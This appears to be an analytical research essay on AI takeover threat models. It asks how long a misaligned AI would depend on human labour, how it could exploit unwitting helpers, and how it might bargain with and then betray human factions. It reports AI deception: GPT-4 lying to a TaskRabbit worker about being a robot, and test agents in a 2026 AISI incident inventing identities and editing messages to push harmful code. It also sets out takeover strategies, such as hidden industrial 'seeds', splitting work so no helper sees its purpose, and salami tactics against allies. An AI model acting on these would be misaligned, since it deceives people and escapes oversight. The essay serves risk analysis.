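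Cotra replies that today's robots are probably limited more by their control software than by their bodies, and that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own supply chain. In her January article, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay that automation by more than a couple of years once the technology was good enough. Lunch deliveries are a weak guide to the chip industry, whose customers are desperate for its products. But someone has to service the robots in a chip plant too, and Lee is right that wear and repair often decide whether a machine is worth using.

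They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left behind only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of those workers know the quirks of particular machines. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, since it would be profitable, and expects later systems to learn the rest by trial and error.

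Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for mass production is close to the table's 17 years for a slow start that accelerates, so the larger disagreement must be about when a good enough robot will exist. Lee's median leaves 30 to 40 years for that. Cotra has millions of robots in mind, not a billion. But growing from 50,000 to 10 million is also a 200-fold increase, which takes 4.9 years even at the fastest pace in the table. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires robots that can do nearly everything by about 2031, unless AI invents a replacement for them. She considers that possible, and mentions tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop.

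Ten years seems too short for the robot route, because the robots, factories and supply chains would all need to go well in quick succession. Fifty years seems too long if AI keeps improving as it has since 2024, because much of what Lee is waiting for is engineering that AI could speed up. A reasonable guess is 10 to 30 years, but the evidence doesn't rule out ten or fifty years.

### Would an AI have to wait?

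An AI that could not yet look after itself would seem to have a strong reason to keep people alive, because killing them would probably destroy it too. Jeffrey Heninger made this argument for AI Impacts in response to the idea that a powerful AI might kill everyone in the same second. He points out that people run the power stations and replace the parts that break, and that AI chips last only about five to seven years. Making new chips depends on specialists scattered around the world, who learned much of their work from each other.

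He also says the AI might work out how to do these things itself, but it couldn't be sure without practising. People would notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could also force or persuade the specialists to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of a great many people in many countries.

Heninger's argument applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI that had short-term goals, or that had badly misjudged its own abilities, might kill people anyway. Heninger accepts this and compares such an act to murder-suicide. He adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

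The most important reply is that, to act, an AI would need only enough chips and spare parts to last until it could build a working chip industry. Meta's fault rate while training Llama 3, about 9% of the chips per year, gives a rough idea of how long the chips might last. If every such fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half would still be working after about 7.3 years.

A large stock would last much longer. If an AI began with the 3.4 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, needed only 100,000, and lost 9% a year, it would have enough for 37 years. If half the chips failed every five years, which is closer to the lifetime Heninger gives, it would have enough for 25. The 9% is only an assumption about permanent failures, since a restart clears some faults. Chips without technicians or proper cooling might fail much faster. But even 25 years is longer than Cotra's forecast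 for self-sufficiency, so the lack of a chip industry would not by itself prevent the AI from lasting until then.

Electricity is a more immediate problem, since many power stations would stop within hours or weeks without staff and fuel deliveries. Fuel would last longer if homes and factories no longer used any, but someone would still have to move it to the right power stations and repair the lines. An AI can therefore rely on its existing chips only if it also has a way to supply power and do maintenance.

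### Rebuilding from very little

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has argued with a reader about how little an AI would need to start again. The reader thought that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months if modern civilisation collapsed, and expected an AI that had not automated the economy first to need at least 300 years before it could keep producing robots.

Byrnes asked him to imagine that everyone had died and left behind one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots can build more robots from scrap, and each extra chip and panel they salvage can run another AI. Solar panels last for decades, and homes and data centres would contain a huge number of chips. The AI might need a long time to make new chips, but Byrnes thought it could begin with much slower and simpler methods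 than companies use today, because it would not have to compete on cost.

The reader objected that the power stations would fail. Byrnes pointed out that his AI didn't use the grid, and the reader then agreed that the AI could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

That concession was reasonable, but it depends on how Byrnes set up the example. The largest models of 2026 run on groups of chips that need far more electricity than one panel supplies, and the reader still expected the first dangerous AI systems to need a lot of computing power. The two robots would also have to repair each other from the first day. Byrnes mentions cheap robots that can cook a meal under remote control, but that is poor evidence that they could rebuild a worn joint from scrap. Heninger's original point was that an AI that tried this would be risking its whole future on skills it had never tested.

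A more cautious AI could prepare its own industrial base in advance. Carl Shulman, talking to Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, called such a base a seed. It might be a few isolated sites with enough equipment to make tools, then better tools, and eventually a whole industry. It wouldn't have to be as efficient as today's factories, as long as it made parts faster than its own wore out. Shulman suggests that an AI with a seed might accept enormous destruction elsewhere, including the loss of most of its own copies. Training constantly creates and deletes copies, so the AI might not have learned to value any one of them.

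US manufacturing adds value worth about 48% of its capital each year, far more than the value of the capital that wears out. A seed may have less room to grow than this suggests, because American factories buy materials and parts from the rest of the world, while a seed would have to make everything itself, including its chips. Shulman acknowledges this limit. With current technology, the seed would have to be very large, which would make it hard to hide. A small one would need technology that nobody has invented yet.

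Shulman also explains why a patient AI might not take the risk. If it had secretly escaped human control, people would go on building chip plants, robots and automated weapons, believing they were still in charge, and the AI would need them less each year. It might still act early if it feared discovery or a rival AI. Otherwise, its dependence on people would give it a reason to wait and behave well, but not to abandon its plan to take over.

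### Needing people alive, at work or willing

Cotra doesn't expect a clear date when AI will stop needing people. She thinks there will probably be an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs, and nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. AI also needs people in more than one way, and each need can end at a different time.

| What the AI needs | When the need ends | What it gives people |
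|---|---|---|
| Some people alive | When machines can maintain and replace themselves, or stocks will last until they can | Survival, for those it needs |
| Human labour in a particular job | When machines do that job well enough | A reason to keep those workers |
| The workers' consent | When the AI can force the work, or find enough others who are willing | The ability to bargain or refuse |

Even if an AI depended completely on human labour, that would not protect everyone. Cotra guesses that the AI systems of 2026 need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Those people need farmers, doctors and families, so the true number is probably higher, but it could still be a small part of the world's population.

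An AI could stop needing people's consent long before it stops needing their labour, much as Cortés could hang Xicotencatl in 1521 and keep his army. Cotra thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Lee expects that at least a decade before robots can replace people, an AI could in theory run a whole society of workers who wore cameras and followed its instructions through earpieces, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

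For this reason Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI systems depend on. If the number is in the millions, an AI would have to keep whole countries working. If it falls to a few thousand, a small group of volunteers or prisoners might be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall that far before robots could do everything. He argues that somebody has to be at the mine in Chile when the machine jams, and somebody else in the crawl space where the cable runs. The remaining jobs would be spread across the world, so no single group could do them all.

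The number of people an AI depends on might not fall steadily either. In Forethought's first stage, AI draws more people into physical work, so an AI could depend on more human workers in 2030 than it does now. A war that destroyed robots or cut off a supply of parts could also raise the number again, as the world wars increased Britain's need for Indian soldiers. Workers who had lost leverage might then regain some, if they were still alive and knew how to do the job.

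## Asking whether human helpers would know whom they were helping

Even if an AI needed human workers, it might have to pay them only ordinary wages, because they might be unwitting helpers, who don't know that they are working for an AI or what the work is for.

Suppose an electrician charges $400 a day, and an AI has a plan worth $1 million to it that will fail unless he spends a day on the wiring. If he knew this and nobody else could do the job, he could ask for far more than $400. He could also refuse, or warn other electricians so they would refuse too. If he thinks he is wiring an ordinary warehouse, he will charge $400, however much the AI needs him.

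### Four kinds of ignorance

Helpers can be ignorant of different things, and some kinds of ignorance cost them more leverage than others.

| What the helper doesn't know | Example | What the helper can still do |
|---|---|---|
| That the client is an AI | A freelancer in a 2023 test of the model GPT-4 | Refuse a task that looks wrong in itself |
| What the AI wants, though the helper knows it is an AI | A courier who takes errands from an AI agent | Refuse to work for any AI, or charge it more |
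| What the whole project is, though the helper knows one task in it | A machinist who makes one part | Ask questions and compare notes with other workers |
| What will happen afterwards | The Tlaxcalans | Bargain hard, but perhaps for the wrong things |

The Tlaxcalans knew who Cortés was, what he wanted and how badly he needed them, but they misjudged what Spain would do once the Aztecs had fallen. The Māori chiefs who signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840 were in a similar position. Both groups got something in return for their consent, while someone who helps an AI without knowing it can expect only wages.

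Many people have worked without knowing what their work was for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, worked at plants that enriched uranium for the atomic bomb, and most learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But they knew that their employer was connected with the American war effort, and many would presumably have agreed to the work if they had known its purpose. An AI's helpers might not even know that they were working for an AI.

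### The worker who asked if he was talking to a robot

The best-known case of an AI misleading a worker comes from early 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR, was testing GPT-4's abilities before OpenAI released it. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated software, so it contacted a freelancer on TaskRabbit, an online market for odd jobs. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) reproduces the exchange. The freelancer asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 said it was not and claimed that a vision impairment made the images hard for it to see, and the freelancer then helped.

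The researchers steered the model a good deal. They suggested TaskRabbit and later reminded the model that it could ask a person for help. They also prompted it to reason out loud, and in that reasoning it decided, without being told to lie, to hide what it was and make up an excuse. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post, asks how a model that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA had managed to pay a worker, and finds that the researchers had provided the means. The centre's own record also includes a second puzzle, which the model planned to give to another copy of itself. The copy would have been no better at solving it, and a researcher stepped in.

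GPT-4 could therefore lie plausibly to a worker in 2023, but it needed people to set up the exchange and keep it going. The freelancer guessed from the request alone that an AI was asking, but had no way to check GPT-4's denial. Later models need much less human guidance, so the test is now more useful as evidence about the worker than about the AI.

### RentAHuman in 2026

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, invites people to sign up for errands and other physical tasks that AI agents can't do, so workers there know that a client may be an AI. Semafor reported that an agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

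The number of sign-ups is a poor guide to how much work gets done. Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, compared the site's early claims with the profiles researchers could find, and Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* counted the agents offering work. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all the public listings on 20 February. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, got a count of finished tasks from one of the founders.

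| Time in 2026 | People signed up, according to the site | Signs of real activity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | More than 70,000 | 83 visible profiles, about 70 AI agents | Landes |
| Some days later | 164,457 | 81 AI agents posting jobs | Financial Express |
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303 listings | Mehta and Deshkumar |
| March | More than 590,000 | About 5,500 finished tasks | Becher |

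By March there was about one finished task for every 107 people who had signed up. Many had probably joined out of curiosity, since Landes reports that only 13% had connected the digital wallet needed to receive payment. The site's *Hire humans for any task* page later advertised more than 787,000 profiles but gave no number of finished tasks.

Becher also gives 11,300 active listings, but Mehta and Deshkumar found only 303. They noticed that the site's homepage showed 12,049 "total bounties" on the day they collected their data, exactly the number of places for workers in their 303 listings. One listing can offer hundreds of places, so Becher's figure probably counts places too. Clients had filled fewer than 3% of the places.

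A client offered $40 for someone to collect a package from a post office in San Francisco. Thirty people applied, but after two days nobody had done it, so the problem wasn't a shortage of willing workers. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes what may be the same listing, for a registered package. That might explain the failure, since a post office will not normally hand a registered package to just anyone.

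Most of the clients may not have been AI agents either. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that clients had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 that offered actual tasks, 676 were labelled as coming from a human client and 72 as coming from an agent or bot. The clients or the site supplied these labels, and nobody had verified them. Becher cites a reporter's complaint that company founders were closely managing the supposedly independent agents to promote their own businesses. Futurism noted that the usual job had become holding up a sign in public. RentAHuman is good evidence that many people would consider working for an AI, but weak evidence that AI agents can organise them.

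### What thirty applicants do to the price

Knowing who the client is may not help a worker much. Suppose thirty people apply for an errand, and the lowest pay that each would accept rises in one-dollar steps from $11 to $40. The applicant who would accept $11 can ask for up to $12, because above that the next person would take the job for less. The price would be the same even if the errand were worth $1 million to the client.

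| Who is willing | How many the client needs | Highest pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 1 | $12 |
| Every second applicant, starting with the $12 one | 1 | $14 |
| One applicant | 1 | Whatever the errand is worth to the client |
| All 30 | 20 | $31 |

In the second row, half the applicants learn what the errand is for and refuse, yet the price rises by only $2. This is discouraging for anyone who puts their hope in informed workers. Refusal has a large effect only when nearly everyone joins in, as the East India Company's sepoys found.

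But needing a larger share of the available workers raises what a client has to pay them, as the last row shows. A client that needs twenty of the thirty has to pay enough to attract people who don't much want the job. If it needs all thirty, any one of them can hold out for more. An AI that wanted a few parcels moved would pay a courier's normal wage. An AI that needed most of the people who can maintain lithography machines would have to offer much more, because the machines' other owners would be bidding for them too. This would be true even if none of the workers knew why the AI wanted them.

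The prices on RentAHuman are consistent with this. The median listing that Mehta and Deshkumar collected offered $25 and had 29 applicants. In The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, a WIRED reporter asked for only $5 an hour and got no offers. Low demand probably explains his result better than competition does. When he applied for jobs himself, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated, which he found unpleasant. He earned nothing in two days.

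Some workers have to do the work before they have a deal. One of the two researchers applied for a small job on the site, did what the listing asked and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Clients who can get a task done during the application stage have no reason to bargain afterwards.

### The reviewer who refused

A person who can inspect the work may be able to refuse it without knowing whom it is for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such a case in its own tests in July 2026. It disclosed in *AISI's Incident Report* that August that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

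The most serious action involved an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept. According to Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), an agent proposed harmful code and invented several online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. A human reviewer recognised that the code was harmful and rejected it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

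Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, and that agents went outside the test in ten of those runs. They took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had given the agents live internet access and switched off safeguards that the companies normally use. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance". According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

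The freelancer in the GPT-4 test had only the client's word for who it was, whereas the reviewer could read the code and judge whether it was harmful without knowing who sent it. We should expect refusals like this when people can tell from the work what it is for, and far fewer when the work looks the same whatever its purpose, such as making a delivery or installing wiring. We also can't infer from one refusal how often people refuse. Somebody noticed this attempt, and a successful one might have gone unnoticed for longer.

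### Answering a suspicious helper

A helper who becomes suspicious may ask questions, and an AI may be very good at answering them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers at AISI and the University of Oxford, AI was more persuasive than laypeople, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers.

The canvassers were the hardest test for the AI because they persuade strangers for a living. The researchers recruited 19 from a British firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations. The canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

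The study also measured whether people would give real money to charity. The canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by about three times as much (95% interval: 16.6 to 26.0 points). The people it talked to rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging a donation the researchers asked about, including stirring emotion and explaining what the money would achieve.

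These differences are large, and donations are more convincing evidence than a survey of opinions would be. But the canvassers communicated by text, so they could not use their voices or faces. Most people also already approve of giving to charity. If an AI asked an engineer to do something dangerous, the engineer would have more to lose and could talk it over with colleagues.

Persuasion matters most for helpers who know a great deal. An AI could admit what it was, describe the work accurately and still convince them that everything would turn out well. They would then be much like the Tlaxcalans, who were free to bargain but were wrong about what they would get from the deal.

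### Why hidden help has limits

An AI that hides its purpose may be able to get as much human help as it likes with errands, but a large project is harder to hide. Timothy B. Lee made this point about secret robot factories, which would need permits and specialists who might recognise what they were making. Suppliers ask questions too, since anyone who gives credit wants to know who will pay.

Oak Ridge is the best counterexample, since most workers on the huge project there did not know its purpose. But the American government owned the land, could censor the press and could order people not to ask questions, yet the Soviet Union still learned about the bomb programme from spies inside it. An AI without a government behind it would have none of those powers, so it would do better with work that already looked ordinary, such as building a commercial data centre.

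Every extra helper also adds to the risk that someone will work out the truth and report it. Suppose each helper has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so.

| Helpers | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

The 0.1% is invented, and splitting the work into smaller pieces would lower it. If each helper had a one in 100,000 chance of reporting the AI, 5,000 helpers would produce a report only about 5% of the time, and somebody would also have to believe it. Still, a helper whose labour the AI could replace for $12 might do it great damage by telling the police what he knew. He could not easily use this to get higher pay, since threatening to talk would give the AI a reason to silence him. The risk of being reported therefore limits how many people an AI could safely use more than it raises their pay.

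JURIST's legal commentary *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* explains why splitting up the work is a problem for the law. An agent can divide one goal into many harmless-looking errands for different people, none of whom sees enough to know what they are helping with. If the result is a crime, a prosecutor may find that no worker intended it and that the agent has no legal identity.

Identity checks could help workers learn who their clients are, but at present they mostly serve the client. YeckehZaare found that 30.9% of the listings with actual tasks asked workers to prove their identity. In February, the site's data described the client as human in 300 of 303 listings, although 99 came through channels built for software. A person could have been behind any of those 99, and a worker had no reliable way to tell. Mehta and Deshkumar want to require sites to disclose whether a client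 is an AI agent.

A misaligned AI that was willing to lie would ignore such a rule, so somebody else would have to enforce it. Banks are the obvious choice because they already have to check their customers' identities. JURIST notes that RentAHuman pays workers through ordinary card and bank transfers, and that it told the commentary's author, who registered from Iran, that its jobs were not available there. A site that can turn away workers because of their country could also demand the name of a person or company responsible for each client. An AI could still find someone to lend it a name, but that person would be one more helper who might ask questions.

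Disclosure would also leave the AI's aim unknown. Hundreds of thousands of people signed up for a site that openly said their boss might be a machine, so many would probably take the work even if they knew an AI was hiring them. Disclosure would help more with jobs where workers are few and hard to replace. If the engineers who maintain chip plants knew that an AI was hiring them, they could at least ask what it wanted before agreeing to work for it.

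## Weighing deals between an AI and human factions

Some people might help an AI against other people even if they knew what it was. Tlaxcala sided with Cortés because the Aztecs were close to conquering it, and a state that was losing a war or falling behind its rivals might make a similar choice. Its leaders could bargain with the AI, which unwitting helpers can't do. But an AI that needed the state's help this year might not need it in ten years.

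### What an AI could offer a lagging state

Carl Shulman described how such deals might come about when he spoke to Patel in 2023. He imagined a misaligned AI that had escaped its developers' control but could not yet win alone. His argument has four steps:

1. The leading powers distrust each other and race to build better AI, so states that have fallen behind fear they will soon be helpless.
2. The AI offers one of these states the technology to catch up. In return it wants workers and sites for server farms or robot factories that it would control.
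3. The state has good reason not to trust the AI, but it can check some of the benefits immediately.
4. If the state refuses, the leading powers pull further ahead, or another government accepts the offer first.

Shulman concludes that human factions, each pursuing its own interests, could do much of the work of subjugating humanity. He expects the AI to combine its offers with threats against countries and their leaders.

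Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he thought an AI might get such help by posing as a human group. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never chosen the governments it was supposed to obey, that it had nothing against human survival, and that it could reward its helpers while giving up little itself. Patel then gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced shrewd southern conservatives that he was on their side, and turned against their cause once he was president. Johnson was one of their own, though, and a government would presumably be warier of an escaped AI. Still, Patel would have to be right about every government that could provide what the AI needs, because one willing government would be enough.

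States can accept a deal that is bad for all of them because each fears that another will accept first. In the example below, two lagging states receive the same offer. The scores are invented, and higher scores are better for the state that is choosing.

| The state's choice | If the other state refuses | If the other state accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 10 |
| Accept, judged by the first few years | 60 | 20 |
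| Accept, if the AI later breaks its promises | 40 | 20 |

If the two states consider only the first few years, each does better by accepting the AI's deal whatever the other does, so both accept and get 20 instead of 50. If they expect the AI to break its promises, each does better by refusing, as long as it believes the other will refuse too. They could solve this with what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a conditional commitment, a promise to cooperate if and only if the other side does. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon thinks a few states could easily settle a problem like this by talking, if coordination were the only difficulty.

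One state could make a secret deal with the AI. A state on the verge of defeat might score only 10 even if everyone refused, so a score of 40 would be a big improvement, as the alliance with Cortés may have seemed to Tlaxcala.

### Stronger allies, but fewer of them

Shulman also points out that the more an AI strengthens each ally, the fewer allies it needs. He notes that in the initial fighting of the two Iraq wars, American forces destroyed enemy equipment at a ratio of roughly 100 to 1, largely because their weapons were better aimed. An AI that improved an ally's weapons that much might need one ally where Cortés needed several.

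Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows in a bargaining model that if an AI needs only one ally and can get the same help from any of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had without a deal. That can be less than it had before the AI appeared, because the AI may arm its neighbour instead.

Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the far better-armed Americans. Shulman answered that the Americans could destroy any fixed position, but ethics, law and concern for their reputation held them back. He added that an AI could find rebels through the cameras and microphones in billions of phones. But an AI without robots would still need people to arrest those rebels, so, like the Spaniards in Mexico, it might need more allies to rule a country than to defeat its army.

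The ally would also be in danger before it became strong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that states have a reason to attack a rival that is about to develop AI far beyond human ability. Shulman thinks an AI's allies would quickly become too dangerous to attack, but their enemies could foresee this and attack first.

### Rival AIs and the price of help

The economist James Miller suggests why an AI might want human allies even if it could soon do without them. He imagines several groups of AIs that all hope to take over. The first to act could seize poorly defended resources such as data centres, but it would also start a war with humans that it might not be ready for. A group that waited would be stronger, but a rival might act first. Miller thinks a group that could count on human allies might therefore attack sooner. Cortés also attacked early, because he didn't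 want another European to conquer the Aztecs.

Suppose an AI that acts now has a 20% chance of winning alone and a 50% chance with human allies. If it waits two years, its chance of winning alone rises to 60%, provided no rival has acted. Without rivals, it would wait and offer people nothing. If there is a 50% chance that a rival acts first, waiting gives it only a 30% chance of winning, so acting now with allies improves its chances by 20 percentage points. With these numbers, it should act early with allies if the chance of a rival acting first is more than one in six.

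Miller's argument assumes that the AIs have different goals, that some of them expect to fall behind the others, and that none suddenly becomes far stronger than everyone else. Shulman adds that an AI might hurry because it expected a later model to replace it. The argument would not apply if there were only one serious contender and it felt secure.

So an AI would need human allies most when it was weakest, and would presumably offer them the most then. But it would also be more likely to lose, and its allies would lose with it, as they do half the time in the example.

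The AI's promises would also be hard to believe. Fearon (2004) describes a similar problem in civil wars. A government weakened by a coup or an economic crisis may want to offer rebels more autonomy, but the rebels know it could take the autonomy back once it recovers. The two sides may fight for years even though both would prefer a settlement. The Indian National Congress had a similar reason to reject Britain's offer of self-government in 1942.

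### Why a rising power can't bind itself

In Fearon's theory, a commitment problem can arise even if neither side lies or misjudges the other, and both would prefer some agreement to a war. If one side is growing stronger, nothing will stop it from demanding more later. The declining side may attack first because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept".

Suppose an ally has a 70% chance of defeating its AI partner today but only a 10% chance next year. Controlling everything is worth 10 a year to the ally, and it values each year 10% less than the one before, so permanent control is worth 100. Fighting a war reduces the ally's payoff by 5.

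- If it fights now, it can expect 70 − 5 = 65.
- If it waits, it gets at most 10 this year, even if the AI lets it have everything. After that the AI need only offer it what a war would then be worth, 10 − 5 = 5, or 4.5 today. The total is 14.5.

The ally should therefore attack now, however generous the AI is this year. Fearon's general condition for attacking is:

**d × later odds − present odds > c × (1 − d)²**

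The odds are the rising side's chances of winning. The declining side gives next year *d* times the weight of this year, and its cost of war is *c*, measured in years of controlling everything. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.51, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

This is a problem for the AI as well. If Tlaxcala's rulers had foreseen the next eighty years, they could have destroyed Cortés's force in July 1520. An AI whose allies understood their position might get no help unless it could find a way to bind itself to its promises.

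People often keep promises because they expect to deal with each other again. That may not work here, for a reason Fearon illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to live in the same town, neither can rely on being able to punish a betrayal, because it might kill him.

### When a promise stops paying

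Suppose an AI gives up 10 units of value a year by keeping a promise to an ally, and the ally's continued help is worth 15. Breaking the promise would save the AI 10 but lose it 15, so it keeps the promise. If robots cut the value of the help to 3, the AI gains 7 a year by breaking the promise. It will keep its word only if damage to its reputation or some form of enforcement would take away at least that much.

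The table assumes that the value of the help falls by 2 a year.

| Year | Value of the ally's help | Smallest penalty that keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | None |
| 3 | 11 | None |
| 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 |

Keeping the promise stops benefiting the AI in year 4, when the ally's help is still worth more than half of what it was at the start. Until then, an AI that would never break its word pays the ally exactly as much as one that will break it as soon as that is profitable, so the ally can infer almost nothing about the fourth year from the first three. The AI can also avoid openly breaking the promise by offering 8 instead of 10, which an ally with no alternative may accept.

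A more modest promise would last longer. If keeping it took only 2 a year from the AI, the AI would still keep it in year 7. This partly supports Shulman's suggestion that a powerful AI might treat its helpers well because doing so would take few of its resources. But once the help is worth nothing, the AI needs to face a penalty for breaking even a small promise. Mohseni replies similarly to people who expect economic growth to protect humanity, arguing that growth reduces the share of resources needed to satisfy people but doesn't give an AI that doesn't care about them a reason to do it.

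### Losing ground a slice at a time

Much of what an AI would ask for, such as land and factories, would also make it stronger in the next round of bargaining. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models this for two states that share a territory. Each year one state proposes how to divide it, and the other accepts or goes to war. The outcome depends on how much a little extra territory improves a state's chances of winning a war.

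The table applies his equations to an AI that starts with 60% of the resources it shares with an ally.

| Year | AI's share if small gains matter a lot in war | AI's share if they matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 62% |
| 6 | 74% | 64% |
| 9 | 100% | 66% |

*Calculated here. The ally values next year at 90% of this year, and a war would cost it as much as all the resources are worth in a year. The odds of winning equal the cube of the ratio of the two sides' resources in the middle column, and its square root in the last.*

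After three years, the two cases differ by only 3 percentage points. By year 9, one ally has lost everything, while the other still has a third of the resources and would never fall below about 29%. Neither goes to war, because each time it would lose more by fighting than by giving up the next slice. A deal with an AI would probably be closer to the middle column, because robot factories can build more factories. This is a guess, since Fearon's model covers territory, which doesn't multiply.

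If a concession is too big to make gradually, war can result. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then attacked, starting a war that Fearon thinks both sides clearly wanted to avoid.

### Making promises hold

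*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that going back on it becomes impossible or costly. A commitment is credible if others believe it. The report warns that the ability to make credible commitments can be used for harm as well as good. An AI that could make its promises credible could presumably make its threats credible too.

**Rewards given in advance.** An ally that receives its reward before helping doesn't need to trust the AI to deliver it. The ally could then refuse to help, but the two sides can avoid this by exchanging small instalments. A cure for a disease would be a good reward because the ally could test it and keep it. Weapons or robots would be poor rewards because the AI might have built in a way to control them. Rewards given in advance also don't make the ally safe, because an AI that becomes strong enough can take back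 whatever it gave. And the weak, hurried AI in Miller's argument may have little to give.

**Control of a bottleneck.** If the ally controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, the value of its help stays at 15 instead of falling to 3. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit its new strength to avoid being attacked, so an AI might agree to leave chip production under its ally's control. This is the most promising remedy in the early years, when the AI also depends on large server farms that are easy to find and destroy. But the AI would have good reason to stockpile chips and develop a substitute. The bottleneck would also protect only the people who controlled it. Mohseni points out that everyone else would then depend on how that group treated them.

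**Enforcement by others.** Tlaxcala could appeal to the Spanish king, who had his own reasons to restrain the settlers. An AI's human allies might turn to rival states or other AIs, but an AI that had taken over the world would have no outsider left to fear. Mohseni adds that if another AI enforced the agreement, people would have to trust that AI instead.

Reputation has the same weakness. Miller thinks an AI might keep its promises to be known as honest. Suppose each faction it still hopes to recruit is worth 2 a year to it, and all of them would refuse to deal with a traitor. Ten such factions make its reputation worth 20, far more than the 7 it would gain from betrayal in year 7. When only three are left, its reputation is worth 6, so it would gain more from betrayal. The AI's early allies are therefore safest while it is still recruiting, and each new ally brings the end of recruitment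 closer.

**An AI that values keeping its word.** A misaligned AI might still be honest, and if its copies were too, they could keep a promise more consistently than the Spanish officials who ignored royal decrees. But it would be hard for an ally to know whether the AI was honest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country with powerful AI could reassure others, for instance by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its AI must follow. It warns that current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. An ally of a misaligned AI would have even less reason for confidence, because that AI's training would already have failed.

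The trait would also have to be very strong. Mohseni calculates how much weight, from 0 to 1, an AI that no longer needs people must give to human welfare to leave them as well off as they were before AI. If people need 30% of all resources for that, his formula gives a minimum of 0.32 for an AI with a capability of 1, 0.83 for one ten times as capable, and 0.98 for one a hundred times as capable. The exact figures depend on the units and assume the AI can always use more resources. An AI with limited goals might need to care much less.

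Mohseni recommends setting up any such arrangement early, while people can still stop the AI from becoming independent. If they wait, they will have to negotiate enforcement with a stronger AI.

### Who is using whom

A faction is using the AI if it could end the deal tomorrow and be no worse off than before the deal. The AI is using the faction if, each year, ending the deal would hurt the faction more and the AI less. A deal can start as the first kind and become the second, as Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés did.

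Certain signs should worry a faction long before the AI breaks a promise:

- Its workers are building machines that will replace them.
- Only the AI can repair or operate the weapons it has supplied.
- The AI is making similar deals with the faction's rivals.
- Each new demand is too small to fight over, but the AI never gives anything back.

*Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of how states expand without starting a major war, would lead us to expect the last of these. It finds that taking small gains one at a time is most attractive when retaliation would be costly, the gains are easy to make and hard to reverse, more are available, and the expanding power can calm fears about what it will do next. A very persuasive AI would be well placed to calm such fears, so its reassurances should count for little.

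A faction could also test its position by withholding some of its help for a month. If the AI offers better terms, the faction still has leverage. The test is much safer in the first year than in the seventh, when the AI might respond by replacing the faction.
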